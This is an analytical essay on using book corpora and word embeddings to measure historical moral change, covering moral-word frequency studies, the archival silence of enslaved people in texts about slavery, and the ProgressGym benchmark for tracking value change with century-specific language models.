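The Moral Foundations Dictionary, which psychologists published in 2009, lists words for each foundation and for morality in general. Each foundation has "virtue" words for what people value and "vice" words for what they condemn. Six researchers proposed words and removed those with mainly non-moral meanings, such as "just". Four raters then judged whether some of the words were relevant in sample passages.

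Wheeler and colleagues looked up 304 terms from the dictionary in the 2012 version of the general English set, for 1900 to 2007. They expressed each term's frequency in each year as a percentage of its peak. They then averaged these percentages within each set of terms, so a rare word counts as much as a common one. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of this average over the 108 years.

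| Set | Course from 1900 to 2007 | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| General morality | fell steeply until about 1980, then rose steeply | 9.5 |
| Purity | much the same as general morality | 8.7 |
| Group loyalty | rose fairly steadily | 7.2 |
| Harm | fell gently until about 1960, rose steeply from about 1980 | 4.6 |
| Authority | fell until about 1950, peaked in the late 1960s, then fell | 3.2 |
| Fairness | nearly flat, with a fall from the late 1970s | 1.6 |

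Because of the reversal in general morality, someone who had projected the series forward from 1980 would have predicted further decline, when it was in fact about to rise steeply.

To check whether each set of words measured one thing, the researchers split it at random and compared the two halves. In five of the sets the halves rose and fell together, with reliabilities of 0.90 or more. For fairness, the halves moved in opposite directions (−0.82), so the flat line is an average of words whose trends cancelled out. "Unfair", "unjust" and similar terms rose steeply from about 1955 to 1970 and then dropped. The researchers therefore gave up testing whether an individualist morality of harm and fairness had replaced one based on the group.

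The authority series peaked in the 1960s, especially because of vice words such as "defy", "dissent" and "rebel". A book that praised student rebels and a book that condemned them would both have raised the score. Wheeler and colleagues therefore describe their measure as "cultural salience", meaning how prominent a topic is, and it can't show whether people approved of authority.

### Measuring concern by similarity

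Leach and colleagues tried to measure something closer to an attitude, by asking which beings writers associated with concern. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words around it. Words that writers use in similar contexts get similar lists. To compare two words a and b, one treats the lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

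cos(a, b) = Σ a_i b_i / (√Σ a_i² · √Σ b_i²)

The similarity of two words is 1 if their arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose each word has only two numbers, with "dog" at (3, 4), "care" at (4, 3) and "neglect" at (5, 0). The similarity of "dog" and "care" is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and that of "dog" and "neglect" is 15/25 = 0.60. The concern score for "dog" is the difference, 0.36. If "neglect" later moves to (4, −3), its similarity to "dog" falls to 0 and the score rises to 0.96, although "dog" and "care" have not moved.

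The real scores use 18 words for concern, such as "care", "help" and "sympathy", and 11 for indifference, such as "apathy" and "neglect". Each score is a word's average similarity to the first list minus its average similarity to the second, adjusted for how widely the scores vary in that decade. The researchers calculated it for 84 words in six groups: family, allies and companions, marginalised people, outsiders and opponents, animals, and the environment. The embeddings came from an earlier project that trained a separate model on each decade of the Google Books data.

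The scores rose overall (β = 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.18). If this is a standardised coefficient, as the symbol suggests, they rose by about 0.4 standard deviations in 160 years, or roughly a fifth of the gap between family words and outsider words. Leach and colleagues call the trends "quite modest". Concern rose more for marginalised people than for family and allies, but overall concern still rose when the researchers left out the marginalised group.

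The rise persisted after controls for the general positivity of language about each being and for how often each word occurred. It also appeared in a simpler measure that did not adjust for spread, in the Google fiction set, and in the Corpus of Historical American English.

The article does not report a control with morally neutral words, such as "hammer" or "staircase". This is a serious gap because words for things as different as "sister", "invader" and "lake" all moved towards "care" and away from "indifference". A widening circle of concern could explain this, but so could a change in the concern and indifference words themselves, as when "neglect" moved in the example. The second explanation would be more likely if "hammer" moved in the same way.

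Jetter (2024), in *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism*, reached the opposite conclusion. He used the Moral Foundations Dictionary and the 2020 version of the Google data to study six sets of books, in American English, British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian. He added up the frequencies of harm and fairness words, which he calls universal, and subtracted those of loyalty and authority words, which he calls communal. This measure fell in all six sets between 1800 and 2000, though it recovered somewhat in four of them in the later twentieth century. In American books, universal words fell from 0.39% of the text to 0.33%, and communal words rose from 0.65% to 0.72%.

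Both results could be correct, because writers could use fewer words for care while applying them to more kinds of being. Jetter's universal words also include vice terms for harm and injustice, so a society that wrote less about cruelty because it had become less cruel would appear less universalist on his measure. He also warns that survivorship bias would exaggerate the decline if the early books that survive contain more universal language than those that were lost.

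### Technical books, new meanings and new authors

None of the three main studies can exclude every rival explanation.

| | More technical books | Words changing meaning | Different authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kesebir and Kesebir | open | open | open, except for country of publication |
| Wheeler and colleagues | open | reduced by large sets of words | open |
| Leach and colleagues | largely excluded for the overall trend | open | open |

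The growth of scientific text may have made virtue words rarer, and Liberman's random words are consistent with this. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that more science should have made all moral language fall, whereas some of it rose. The word lists weaken this reply because they include words that are common in research, such as "group", "family" and "nation" in the loyalty set and words beginning with "value" in the general set. More social science could therefore produce much of the rise in group-loyalty words. The researchers could have tested this simply by repeating their counts in the fiction set, but they did not.

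Leach and colleagues answer this much better, because they found the same rise in fiction and in a corpus with a stable mix of genres. But these checks used only 38 of the 84 words, and only three of the 14 for marginalised people ("native", "Jew" and "woman"). They therefore provide little evidence about the extra rise for marginalised people, which may be the most interesting finding. Words such as "disabled", "elderly" and "unemployed" could have moved closer to "care" and "help" simply because publishers released more books on nursing and welfare.

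Jetter also found a decline in fiction. His second check, a random sample of at most 6,000 books a year, limits the growth in the number of books but does not hold the mix of books constant. Words such as "because" and "effect" became more common along with communal ones, and he suggests that reason may have strengthened communal morality. More scientific and social-scientific books would produce the same pattern.

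Doll reports that Kesebir and Kesebir thought "hospitality" and "ethics" had become more common because of their other meanings. ("Hospitality" is now also the name of an industry.) Some of the words that fell may likewise have declined because they lost old meanings or because synonyms appeared. The New Republic points out that "down to earth" became popular as "humbleness" declined.

Wheeler and colleagues use large word lists, which reduce the influence of any one word but not the effect of many words changing together. Their list of loyalty vices also includes "foreign", which can appear in a book about trade with no moral content. Meaning is a more basic problem for Leach and colleagues because an embedding records every use of a word. "Care" can mean affection or a service, as in "health care". An additional analysis with the dictionary's words for care gave a similar result, so the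 trend does not depend on one exact list. Repeating the analysis without "care" and "help" would still be worthwhile.

Researchers cannot use the public Google files to test whether the trends came from changes in who became an author. Even the genre-balanced corpus was not balanced by authors' class, gender or age. Kesebir and Kesebir used only American books, but Wheeler and colleagues used books from every English-speaking country, with no information on each country's share. They acknowledge that the growing weight of the United States may have affected their trends. The generational turnover that changed the language of moral obligation in fiction may also have caused the decline of virtue words, but these data can't show whether it did.

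### Books as the object of study

Defenders of this work can reply that published language is worth studying in its own right. Leach and colleagues give a philosophical version of this argument, drawing on Kant, who regarded the public expression of sympathy for the French people's struggle against tyranny as a form of moral progress. On this view, a society that prints more words of concern for strangers has changed in a way that matters, regardless of what individuals privately think.

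If a study aims to describe books themselves, a change in their authors or genres is also part of the result. For example, if publishers replaced sermons with engineering manuals, moral words really did take up a smaller share of what they printed. Jetter similarly notes in a footnote that a change in the type of writing might itself reflect moral change.

The reply works for claims such as "words for courage make up a smaller share of American books than they did in 1901", provided that Google's selection resembles what publishers issued. It is weaker when the selection changes, as Google's switch to publishers' files could make virtue words more common in the data even if publishing had not changed. The reply also does not defend Leach and colleagues' measure if the score rose because "care" had acquired a new meaning, since that would be a misreading of the books themselves.

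Claims about readers need further evidence, as Pechenick and colleagues showed with the example of Frodo, and claims about the whole population need even more. Motherboard quotes Kesebir and Kesebir as saying that "People simply do not think/talk/write about morality and virtue as much anymore," but their data cover only writing for publication. Underwood objected at the time that they had drawn broad cultural conclusions from n-grams, and he blamed failures in academic review. Wheeler and colleagues are more careful in their article, which refers to the culture found in English-language books, but in a popular piece for the World Economic Forum (2019) they describe the study as exploring "changes in 20th century morality".

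Counting moral words misses moral arguments that don't use them. In a comment on *Ngram morality*, a reader notes that people often express moral judgements indirectly, for example by saying "I would never do that". Leach and colleagues give the example of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, which influenced opinion by describing slavery vividly and did not need explicit words of concern.

### Comparisons with surveys and word associations

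Opinion surveys could show whether printed language follows people's views, at least for recent decades, but none of the three studies compared its moral trends with polls from the same years. Garg and colleagues found in 2018 that stereotypes measured from embeddings tracked repeated surveys over time. Leach and colleagues, who cite this study, say that the match was not strong and that nobody fully understands why it exists. Because the study measured stereotypes, it supports a measure of moral concern only indirectly.

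Brooks made a looser comparison, reported in Christianity Today's *The De-moralization of American Culture*, between the decline of virtue words and a survey of new college students. The share who said they were strongly motivated to develop "a meaningful philosophy of life" fell from about 85% in 1967 to 42% in 2000. But wanting a philosophy of life is not the same as valuing honesty or courage. The survey may also have its own composition problem, because students in 2000 came from a wider range of backgrounds than those in 1967.

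Jetter found that communal language tended to decrease, and net universalism to increase, in years when religious language increased, but he cites surveys in five Western countries in which more religious people were less universalist. These results don't directly contradict each other, because he compared years and the surveys compared individuals. But using his book trends to predict individuals' opinions would have given the wrong sign for the relationship between religiosity and universalism.

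Newer methods score words with language models, and researchers can check the scores against people's responses. In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026) began with experiments in which people gave the words that a prompt brought to mind. Responses to "smoking" included "unhealthy", "addiction" and "bad". A concept's moral relevance is roughly the proportion of responses to it that are moral terms.

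No such experiments exist for the 1850s, so the researchers estimated what the responses might have been. They combined data on how often words occurred near each other in old text with embeddings of that text from BERT, a language model that represents a word differently depending on its sentence. They trained a neural network to turn this information into moral scores, then applied it to over 20,000 concepts in the Corpus of Historical American English, from the 1850s to the 2000s.

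Across 937 concepts, the scores had a correlation of 0.67 with results from word associations that people gave between 2011 and 2018. They accounted for about 45% of the variation, which is respectable for a text-based method. But this tests the method only on the present, because the human associations are modern. Most of BERT's original training text is also modern, so the method could carry present-day moral associations back into the nineteenth century, where nobody can test it in the same way.

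Ramezani and colleagues also found that countries and other parties to a conflict had higher moral relevance in wartime than in peacetime, though the difference was small. The score for "Axis" rose sharply in the 1940s, as expected given the Axis powers of the Second World War. It rose again in the 2000s, possibly because President George W. Bush had called a different group of countries an "axis of evil".

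## Slavery and the people who left few texts

A measure of moral language is hardest to interpret when the people a practice harmed most wrote almost none of the text, as with American slavery. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2019) used word embeddings to follow the moral associations of "slavery" from 1800 to 2000. The word began on the border between virtue and vice and moved steadily towards vice. The paper presents its method as a way to reveal "the public's moral perception", but about one in eight people in the United States in 1860 were enslaved, and the text mostly leaves out their views.

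### Scoring a word at three levels

The method classifies a word separately for each decade, at three levels:

- moral relevance: whether the word has to do with morality at all
- moral polarity: whether its associations are with virtue or with vice
- moral category: which of ten kinds of virtue or vice it is closest to, two for each of the five moral foundations

Each level needs seed words, which serve as labelled examples. Xie and colleagues took the moral ones from the Moral Foundations Dictionary. The morally irrelevant ones were words that people had rated as neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

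They tried several classifiers and chose the simplest. It averages the embeddings of each set of seed words to get a central point, or centroid, and measures how far the word being tested lies from each one. If d_c is the distance to the centroid of class c, the probability of that class is

p(c) = exp(−d_c) / Σ_k exp(−d_k)

where the sum runs over all the classes at that level. Suppose "slavery" lies 2.0 units from both the virtue and the vice centroids in one decade. Its probability of being positive is 50%. If it later lies 2.3 units from virtue and 1.8 from vice, the probability falls to 38%.

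The embeddings came from 850 billion words of Google Books text for 1800–1999 and the 410 million words of the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA). To check the classifier, the researchers removed one seed word at a time and tested whether the remaining ones classified it correctly.

| Accuracy on 1990s text | Chance | Google Books | COHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 50% | 84% | 78% |
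| Polarity | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Category | 10% | 59% | 40% |

Accuracy was about as good when averaged over all the decades since 1800 in Google Books. This is useful evidence that the dictionary's virtue words already appeared in different contexts from its vice words in old text. The result doesn't test whether the method places "slavery" correctly.

All the comparisons with human opinion use modern data. The polarity scores correlated at 0.43 with people's ratings of how pleasant some 12,000 words are, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. As the researchers note, "dessert" is pleasant without being moral, so even a perfect match would not have shown that the scores measure moral judgement. They also found a visible correspondence between the 1990s scores and a 2013 survey of attitudes in 40 countries, but they compared only eight topics, such as abortion.

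The scores for other words give reason for caution. Xie and colleagues listed the ten nouns that moved most towards vice over the two centuries, and the list includes "cheerfulness", "candour" and "exertion". English-speaking society is unlikely to have come to disapprove of cheerfulness. The researchers acknowledge that they had no ground truth for these results.

### Reading the curve for slavery

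The score for "slavery" trends downwards and seems to drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. The direction is plausible, since published opinion of slavery did become more hostile, but it is less clear what the curve measures.

An embedding gives each word one position per decade. A position on the border between virtue and vice could mean that writers were lukewarm or that they were split between defenders and opponents. Embeddings also depend more on nearby words than on what a sentence asserts. A planter who wrote that slavery was not cruel still put "slavery" near "cruel". If he wrote about the South's "peculiar institution" instead, his defence would have had little effect on the score for "slavery".

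The drop in the 1860s has at least two possible explanations. Some writers may have changed their minds, and others may have stopped defending slavery in print because they had lost the war and slavery had been abolished. Before the war, Southern authorities had censored the opposing side by keeping abolitionist writing out of the mail. Either kind of silence would move the curve even if nobody's opinion changed.

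Ramezani, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change*, offer a way to find out which texts are responsible for a shift. Their program sorts the documents that mention a person or group into topics. It then estimates what the moral score would have been after the shift if each topic in turn had been missing:

ΔS = | score afterwards without the topic − score before |

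The topic with the smallest ΔS is the most likely source. Suppose a score falls from 0.60 to 0.40. If the score is 0.57 without topic A and 0.42 without topic B, the ΔS values are 0.03 and 0.18, so A accounts for most of the fall.

In *New York Times* articles about Bill Clinton from December 1997 to March 1998, the program traced a fall in his moral score to a topic whose main words included "Lewinsky", "Starr" and "lawyer". It also found plausible topics for the other events tested, such as the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq.

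This test could help explain a fall in the moral score for slavery. If leaving out abolitionist pamphlets restored the earlier score, a historian would know that the fall depended on them and could ask whether they had grown more numerous or more hostile. But the researchers applied the method only to tweets and to news published since 1987, and it needs full texts, which the public Google files lack. Ramezani and colleagues make only "minimal claims about the causes of moral change", because a topic can be a proxy for an event outside the text. The method also cannot estimate the effect of texts that people were unable to write.

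### Few narratives, many editors

The census of 1860 counted about 3.95 million enslaved people in a population of 31.4 million, or 12.6%. They made up about a third of the population in the slave states and 57% in South Carolina. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach them to read or write, though some enslaved people learned anyway. In 1740 South Carolina banned teaching them to write, and in 1830 North Carolina banned teaching them either skill.

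According to the National Humanities Center, about one hundred autobiographies by fugitive or former slaves appeared between 1760 and the end of the Civil War. That is one for every 40,000 people enslaved in 1860 alone. If each had 50,000 words, together they would make up about six of every million words in the Google text. Their share of the text from before the war would be higher, because most of the Google text is more recent. William Andrews's online collection, *North American Slave Narratives, Beginnings to 1920*, has 230 texts, including all the known published narratives, but some are biographies by other people or fiction.

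The autobiographies are also an unusual sample, since their authors had escaped or otherwise become free. White abolitionists edited and published many of them, and they had reasons to choose stories that would persuade white readers. Documenting the American South's *Autobiographies Listed Alphabetically*, a scholarly bibliography, includes an account of Thomas Anderson "Taken from His Own Lips", edited by J. P. Clark. The bibliography treats the narrator as the author, whether he wrote the text or dictated it. According to Documenting the American South, editors may have ghostwritten a few of the accounts. A researcher who gave extra weight to texts by enslaved authors would therefore also give extra weight to their editors.

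### The interviews of the 1930s

Many more accounts come from interviews. The Library of Congress' *Born in Slavery* contains more than 2,300, which a federal employment programme for writers collected between 1936 and 1938. Yetman says in *An Introduction to the WPA Slave Narratives* that these make up over a third of all known first-person accounts.

The interviewers for the Slave Narrative Collection reached less than 2% of the former slaves still alive. According to the Library of Congress' *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection*, they seem to have chosen people mainly by convenience. Most Black people over 85 lived in the countryside, but most of those interviewed lived in cities, near the writers' offices. The collection has three interviews from Kansas and nearly 700 from Arkansas. More than seventy years had passed since emancipation, and most of those interviewed had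 known slavery only as children or teenagers. Many were very poor, and some hoped that the interviewer was a government official who could help them.

Most interviewers were white, and a few belonged to families that had owned slaves. The historian Paul Escott compared the answers given to white interviewers with those given to Black interviewers, in this collection and in an earlier one from Fisk University.

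| Answer | To white interviewers | To Black interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Food under slavery was good | 72% | 46% |
| Unfavourable attitude to former master | 26% | 39% |

If Black researchers had done all the interviews in one decade and white researchers all those in the next, criticism of masters would have appeared to fall by a third even if former slaves' views had not changed. This difference is only a rough measure of the interviewers' influence, because the two groups may have interviewed different kinds of people. The effect also depended on the question. A study of what former slaves said about their families found no sign that the interviewer's race affected the overall picture.

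Some writers and editors then altered or censored the texts. The historian George Rawick compared early drafts of the Texas interviews with the versions sent to Washington and found that most of the deleted material went against white ideas of proper race relations. Interviewers also used dialect spellings, so a count of the word "master" would miss many references to masters.

Researchers who take the interviews at face value can reach badly wrong conclusions. In 1998, the teachers of a community college course in North Carolina, who belonged to the Sons of Confederate Veterans, used the interviews to claim that 70% of slaves had been satisfied with their lives. For the same reason, a language model trained on the interviews might describe slavery as milder than the people interviewed remembered it. The Library of Congress nevertheless considers the interviews essential for understanding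 slavery from the perspective of the enslaved, and thinks ignoring them would be a greater mistake than using them with care.

### How archives acquire gaps

In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argues that silences enter history at four moments: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to tell a story, and when they decide which stories matter. The record of American slavery has gaps from all four. Anti-literacy laws kept many sources from being written, and editors cut material from the Texas interviews before they reached the archive. Until 1972, the full collection of interviews was hard to consult, with over ten thousand pages and no index. Historians had also paid it little attention because they distrusted old people's memories.

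Trouillot's main example is the Haitian Revolution of 1791 to 1804, in which enslaved people overthrew French rule. He argues that most white observers found it unthinkable that enslaved people could plan and win their own freedom, even while it was happening. They blamed the revolution on outside agitators or the planters' mistakes. Historians later wrote little about the revolution.

In his example, plenty of text about the revolution survives, but much of it describes a fight for freedom as disorder, which better scanning cannot fix. A program that analyzes the words around "revolt" in those texts would measure how frightened planters were, and adding more of the same texts would increase the statistical confidence in that result.

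### Testing the argument about missing people

These gaps suggest an argument against reading the curve as a record of public opinion:

1. Enslaved people largely judged their own enslavement to be wrong.
2. They are nearly absent from the corpus.
3. Part of the measured change is therefore a change in who was heard and in what free writers conceded, rather than a change in everyone's views.

The best evidence about what enslaved people thought comes from what they did. *Who Freed the Slaves?*, the CARICOM Reparations Commission's review of Manisha Sinha's history of abolition, gives an estimate of 150,000 fugitives. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson points out in the Prindle Institute for Ethics' interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) that free workers did not travel south and ask to be enslaved. This one-way movement is strong evidence against slaveholders' claim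 that their slaves were better off than Northern wage workers. Enslaved people also broke tools, walked off plantations without a pass, and killed and ate their owners' pigs.

But wanting to be free is different from judging slavery wrong. Anderson connects the two through contractualism, the theory that moral rules are the ones everyone could agree to live under. On this view, enslaved people who resisted were in effect declaring the rules unacceptable. Someone who rejects the theory could say that an escape proves only that a person wanted a better life. A person might also hate being enslaved and still accept slavery for others. According to 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown found that slaves occasionally attacked slavery in many civilisations, but that nobody sustained a moral campaign against it until the British movement of the 1700s.

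The interviews also suggest that views were not uniform. Even among people answering Black interviewers, only 39% expressed an unfavourable attitude to their former masters. But a person could remember a master kindly and still think it wrong that anyone had owned her, and most of the people interviewed had been children while they were enslaved. The interviews are a reason to write "largely" in the first premise, but not strong enough to overturn it.

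Even Anderson sometimes overlooks enslaved people when describing what people in the past believed. In *Interview by Simon Cushing* (2014), she says that three hundred years ago "very few people thought that slavery was morally wrong". This may be true of people who published, or of opinions about slavery as a general institution, but it is probably false if it includes what enslaved people thought of their own treatment.

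The second premise holds for published books because so few slave narratives exist. Enslaved people appear in other people's writing, such as court records and owners' advertisements for runaways, but these sources seldom record what enslaved people thought in their own words.

If enslaved people were nearly absent from the texts throughout, their absence cannot by itself have produced a trend in approval of slavery. But it makes the texts overstate both the population's initial approval and the later fall. Suppose enslaved people and their descendants disapproved of slavery throughout and remained a constant share of the population. The change in approval across the whole population is then the change among everyone else multiplied by everyone else's share.

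The table assumes that approval among free people and their descendants fell by 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Area | Enslaved share, 1860 | Fall in the text | Fall in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12.6% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Slave states | 32% | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| South Carolina | 57% | 0.50 | 0.21 |

The distortion is modest for the country as a whole, because most Americans were free, but in South Carolina the change measured from the text would be more than twice the true change. This calculation relies on evidence from escapes and resistance. Without that evidence, the views of enslaved people could lie anywhere between the bounds for an unrecorded group.

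After emancipation, more Black authors published, which lowered average approval of slavery, though probably only slightly at first. If their share of the writing about slavery had risen from 1% to 10%, and their approval was 0.05 compared with 0.30 among other authors, the average would have fallen by only about 0.02. Most of the drop in the 1860s must therefore have come from white writers, because some changed their minds, some fell silent, or different people were writing. Some conversions were real. John Newton, a slave-ship captain who later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", was deeply religious and had no scruples about his trade at the time. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that he came to regard it with horror only once the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it.

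### Two accounts of abolition

What a model learns from abolition about the causes of moral change depends on who brought abolition about. In one account, a few well-placed people persuaded everyone else. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, describes a group that formed in the late 1780s to convince the British authorities to end the slave trade. He argues that the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath helped bring this about. He also thinks abolition was not inevitable, since a lasting campaign against slavery arose only once.

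Anderson puts more weight on pressure from the people who were wronged. She calls this pressure contention, which includes argument but also litigation, protest and revolution (Anderson 2013, *The Social Epistemology of Morality*). She thinks self-interest biases the powerful, so arguments among them tend to stall. Her example is the eighteenth-century French philosopher Condorcet. He wanted women to have equal rights immediately, but he proposed to keep most people born into slavery enslaved for decades, partly to protect the economy and the slaveholders' fortunes.

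*The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) extends the argument to the years after abolition in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. Freed people contested the terms of their work, and in all three countries they won more freedom than many white abolitionists had argued for on moral grounds.

The two accounts overlap, because a movement led by educated people could still depend on resistance from below. Anderson credits British abolitionists with inventing the modern social movement, with its local committees, petitions and publicity campaigns. The Claremont Review of Books' *Slavery and Emancipation* argues that the steady discontent of the enslaved gave abolitionists evidence against the claim that slavery was benign.

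Neither resistance nor argument looks sufficient on its own to end slavery. Enslaved people resisted in many societies where no abolition movement followed. Anderson's account is also hard to generalise, because animals and young children have gained legal protection without organising to demand it. But those cases do not show that argument alone would have been enough against slaveholders, who had far more to lose than most opponents of animal welfare laws.

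If Brown's account is closer to the truth, the surviving texts contain many of the important causes. A historical language model could learn from pamphlets, speeches and petitions how a small group won over a larger one. It would still have a poor basis for extrapolation, because it would have only one example, a successful movement that might never have happened.

If Anderson is right, the texts contain the arguments but few of the acts that gave them force. The model would then overestimate what argument can achieve. Suppose that the change in published opinion equals a × A + b × R, where A is the amount of published argument and R the amount of resistance. If resistance tends to rise by δ whenever argument rises by one unit, a researcher who measures only argument will estimate its effect as

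a + b × δ

With a = 0.1, b = 0.4 and δ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.3, three times the true effect. Collecting more pamphlets would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce its bias.

The same error would affect predictions. A model trained on the most advanced European writing of the 1780s might have forecast gradual emancipation, as Condorcet proposed, even though many enslaved people already wanted immediate freedom. Such a model would base its predictions of the next moral change on new arguments by educated writers and could miss complaints from people who rarely publish.

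Researchers could reduce the problem by recording resistance separately, for example by using runaway advertisements to count escapes and by dating revolts and strikes. They would themselves have to code these events as acts of refusal, because the owners who wrote the advertisements described the people who escaped as lost property.

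## ProgressGym: extrapolating values from nine centuries of text

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of texts, models and tests for developing AI systems that learn from history how values change, so that the systems can keep up with later changes or anticipate them. They propose this approach, which they call "progress alignment", because they worry that AI systems learn the values of the present and pass them on to large numbers of users, which could make today's moral mistakes harder to correct. They call this problem "value lock-in". ProgressGym treats differences between texts from successive centuries as changes in human values, so its results depend heavily on who wrote the texts.

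### A model for each century

The corpus is 38 gigabytes of text dated between 1221 and 2022. Qiu and colleagues divided it by century and used each part to further train copies of Llama 3, a language model that Meta had already trained on a very large amount of mostly modern text. To stand in for the people of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they made one model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 70 billion. They then taught the 18 models to answer questions, using about 3,000 examples that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had classified as free of moral opinion and of references to any period.

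To measure a model's values, the researchers give it multiple-choice questions and record how probable each answer is. In one question, a student who has missed a graded assignment can either accept the situation or blame a family tragedy. The researchers took 1,868 questions from existing questionnaires and expanded the set to 5,104, partly by having a language model write new ones. The answers produce 19 numbers:

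- five for basic rules, such as "Do not kill"
- five for social rules, such as "Do not deceive"
- five for the moral foundations, such as fairness
- four for traditional, modern, postmodern and "integrated" worldviews

Two models count as having similar values if the cosine between their lists of 19 numbers is close to 1. Most of the numbers are based on probabilities, which can't be negative, so high cosines are easy to get. For example, if one model's numbers are all 0.5, and about half of another's are 0.3 and the rest are 0.7, their cosine is still 0.93.

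The researchers also removed questions that depend on knowledge of a particular time. This makes the centuries easier to compare, but it may exclude some of the questions on which opinion changed most. Their main example of moral progress is the abolition of slavery, yet this filter might remove a question about a slave market.

### Following, predicting and co-evolving

ProgressGym's three tasks each move forward one century at a time. At each step, an algorithm learns which answers the current century's model tends to select and uses them to retrain a separate AI model.

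- **PG-Follow** compares the AI model's values with those of the current century.
- **PG-Predict** compares them with those of all the centuries, giving later ones more weight.
- **PG-Coevolve** also lets the AI model influence people. The researchers train a stand-in for humanity on the next century's answers, to represent ordinary moral change, and then on the AI model's answers. The score depends on how close the stand-in comes to the later centuries.

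The scoring program gives later centuries more weight. For each century, it takes a model's highest similarity to that century or any later one, then adds up the results. If a model's similarities to three successive centuries are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the total is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7. If they are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the total is 2.4. The score therefore counts any resemblance to later centuries as progress, whatever made the later models different, although Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress.

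The researchers tried two kinds of algorithm. "Lifelong" algorithms retrain the AI model on the current century's preferences, without forecasting later ones. "Extrapolative" algorithms forecast the preferences of a later century and retrain the model on those. Either kind can build on the model from the previous step (iterative) or start again from the original model (independent).

The retraining used one of two standard methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then rewards the first model for producing such answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

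| Algorithm | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO | Coevolve, RLHF | Coevolve, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum possible | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Lifelong, iterative | 3.58 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 | not run | not run |
| Lifelong, independent | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.84 | 31.34 | 38.65 | 36.65 |
| First-order forecast, iterative | 0.58 | 6.95 | 5.09 | 31.33 | not run | not run |
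| First-order forecast, independent | 6.24 | 6.78 | 27.16 | 31.00 | failed | 36.54 |
| Second-order forecast, iterative | 2.55 | 6.68 | 18.07 | 30.07 | not run | not run |
| Second-order forecast, independent | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.49 | 29.81 | failed | 38.96 |

Forecasting did not clearly help, even on the prediction task. A lifelong algorithm that made no forecast scored highest there, with 31.68 out of 45. Among the RLHF results, the second-order forecast did best on that task, but many of these scores are hard to interpret because retraining sometimes destroyed a model's ability to follow instructions, and the researchers gave zero to any round in which the model produced no meaningful answers. The score of 0.58 out of 8 is therefore more likely to reflect a broken model than a bad forecast.

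On PG-Coevolve, the second-order forecast with DPO was 0.3 points ahead of the lifelong algorithm with RLHF. The table has one result for each combination and no error bars, so this gap means little. Qiu and colleagues call their results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive", and they ran the tests only on the smaller models.

### Where the text comes from

Multiplying the number of documents from each source by their average length gives its share of the corpus.

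| Source | Documents | Average length (characters) | Share of text | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile of Law | 1,752,484 | 15,146 | 69% | 1710–2022 |
| Early English Books Online | 60,221 | 115,688 | 18% | 1473–1865 |
| Internet Archive | 13,319 | 314,328 | 11% | 1770–2010 |
| Project Gutenberg | 3,130 | 309,769 | 3% | 1221–2011 |

More than two-thirds of a corpus meant to represent human values is therefore legal and administrative writing. ProgressGym uses about a tenth of the Pile of Law, a 256-gigabyte collection. The Internet Archive texts are books that the Library of Congress uploaded, and Project Gutenberg is a free library of e-books. All four sources are overwhelmingly in English.

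The date ranges show which sources could supply each century.

| Century | Sources |
|---|---|
| 13th and 14th | Project Gutenberg |
| 15th | Project Gutenberg, with Early English Books Online from 1473 |
| 16th and 17th | Project Gutenberg and Early English Books Online |
| 18th | both of these, with the Pile of Law from 1710 and the Internet Archive from 1770 |
| 19th | all four, with Early English Books Online ending in 1865 |
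| 20th | Project Gutenberg, the Internet Archive and the Pile of Law |
| 21st | the same three until 2010–11, then only the Pile of Law |

PKU-Alignment, the Peking University group behind *ProgressGym*, says in its slides that it chose sources to cover as much of the millennium as possible. Because no single source was both large and long-running, the group had to join several that start and stop at different dates, so a change in the mix of texts over time was almost unavoidable.

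The dataset's earliest texts come from very few authors. The public version, PKU-Alignment's *ProgressGym-HistText*, opens with ten documents dated 1221 and 1254. Five are versions of works by Snorri Sturluson, an Icelandic chronicler of kings, and the other five are by the theologian Thomas Aquinas. Snorri's history of the Norwegian kings appears three times, in full, in part and in an abridged Finnish translation. A model trained on a century represented this way learns mainly from the few authors whom later readers thought worth translating.

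Even texts by less famous people can survive because of someone famous. One sample from the Pile of Law is an 1804 letter from Daniel Baldwin of Paterson, New Jersey, to Thomas Jefferson. It probably survives because Jefferson was president.

Reprints count as new text here, as they do in Google Books. One sample dated 1831 is an abridgement of *Elements of Criticism* by Lord Kames, a judge and philosopher who died in 1782. It includes his argument that people share a common standard in taste and morals. Someone in 1831 thought the book worth reprinting, so it is fair evidence of what publishers sold, but weaker evidence of what people alive at the time would have written.

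### The decline of religion

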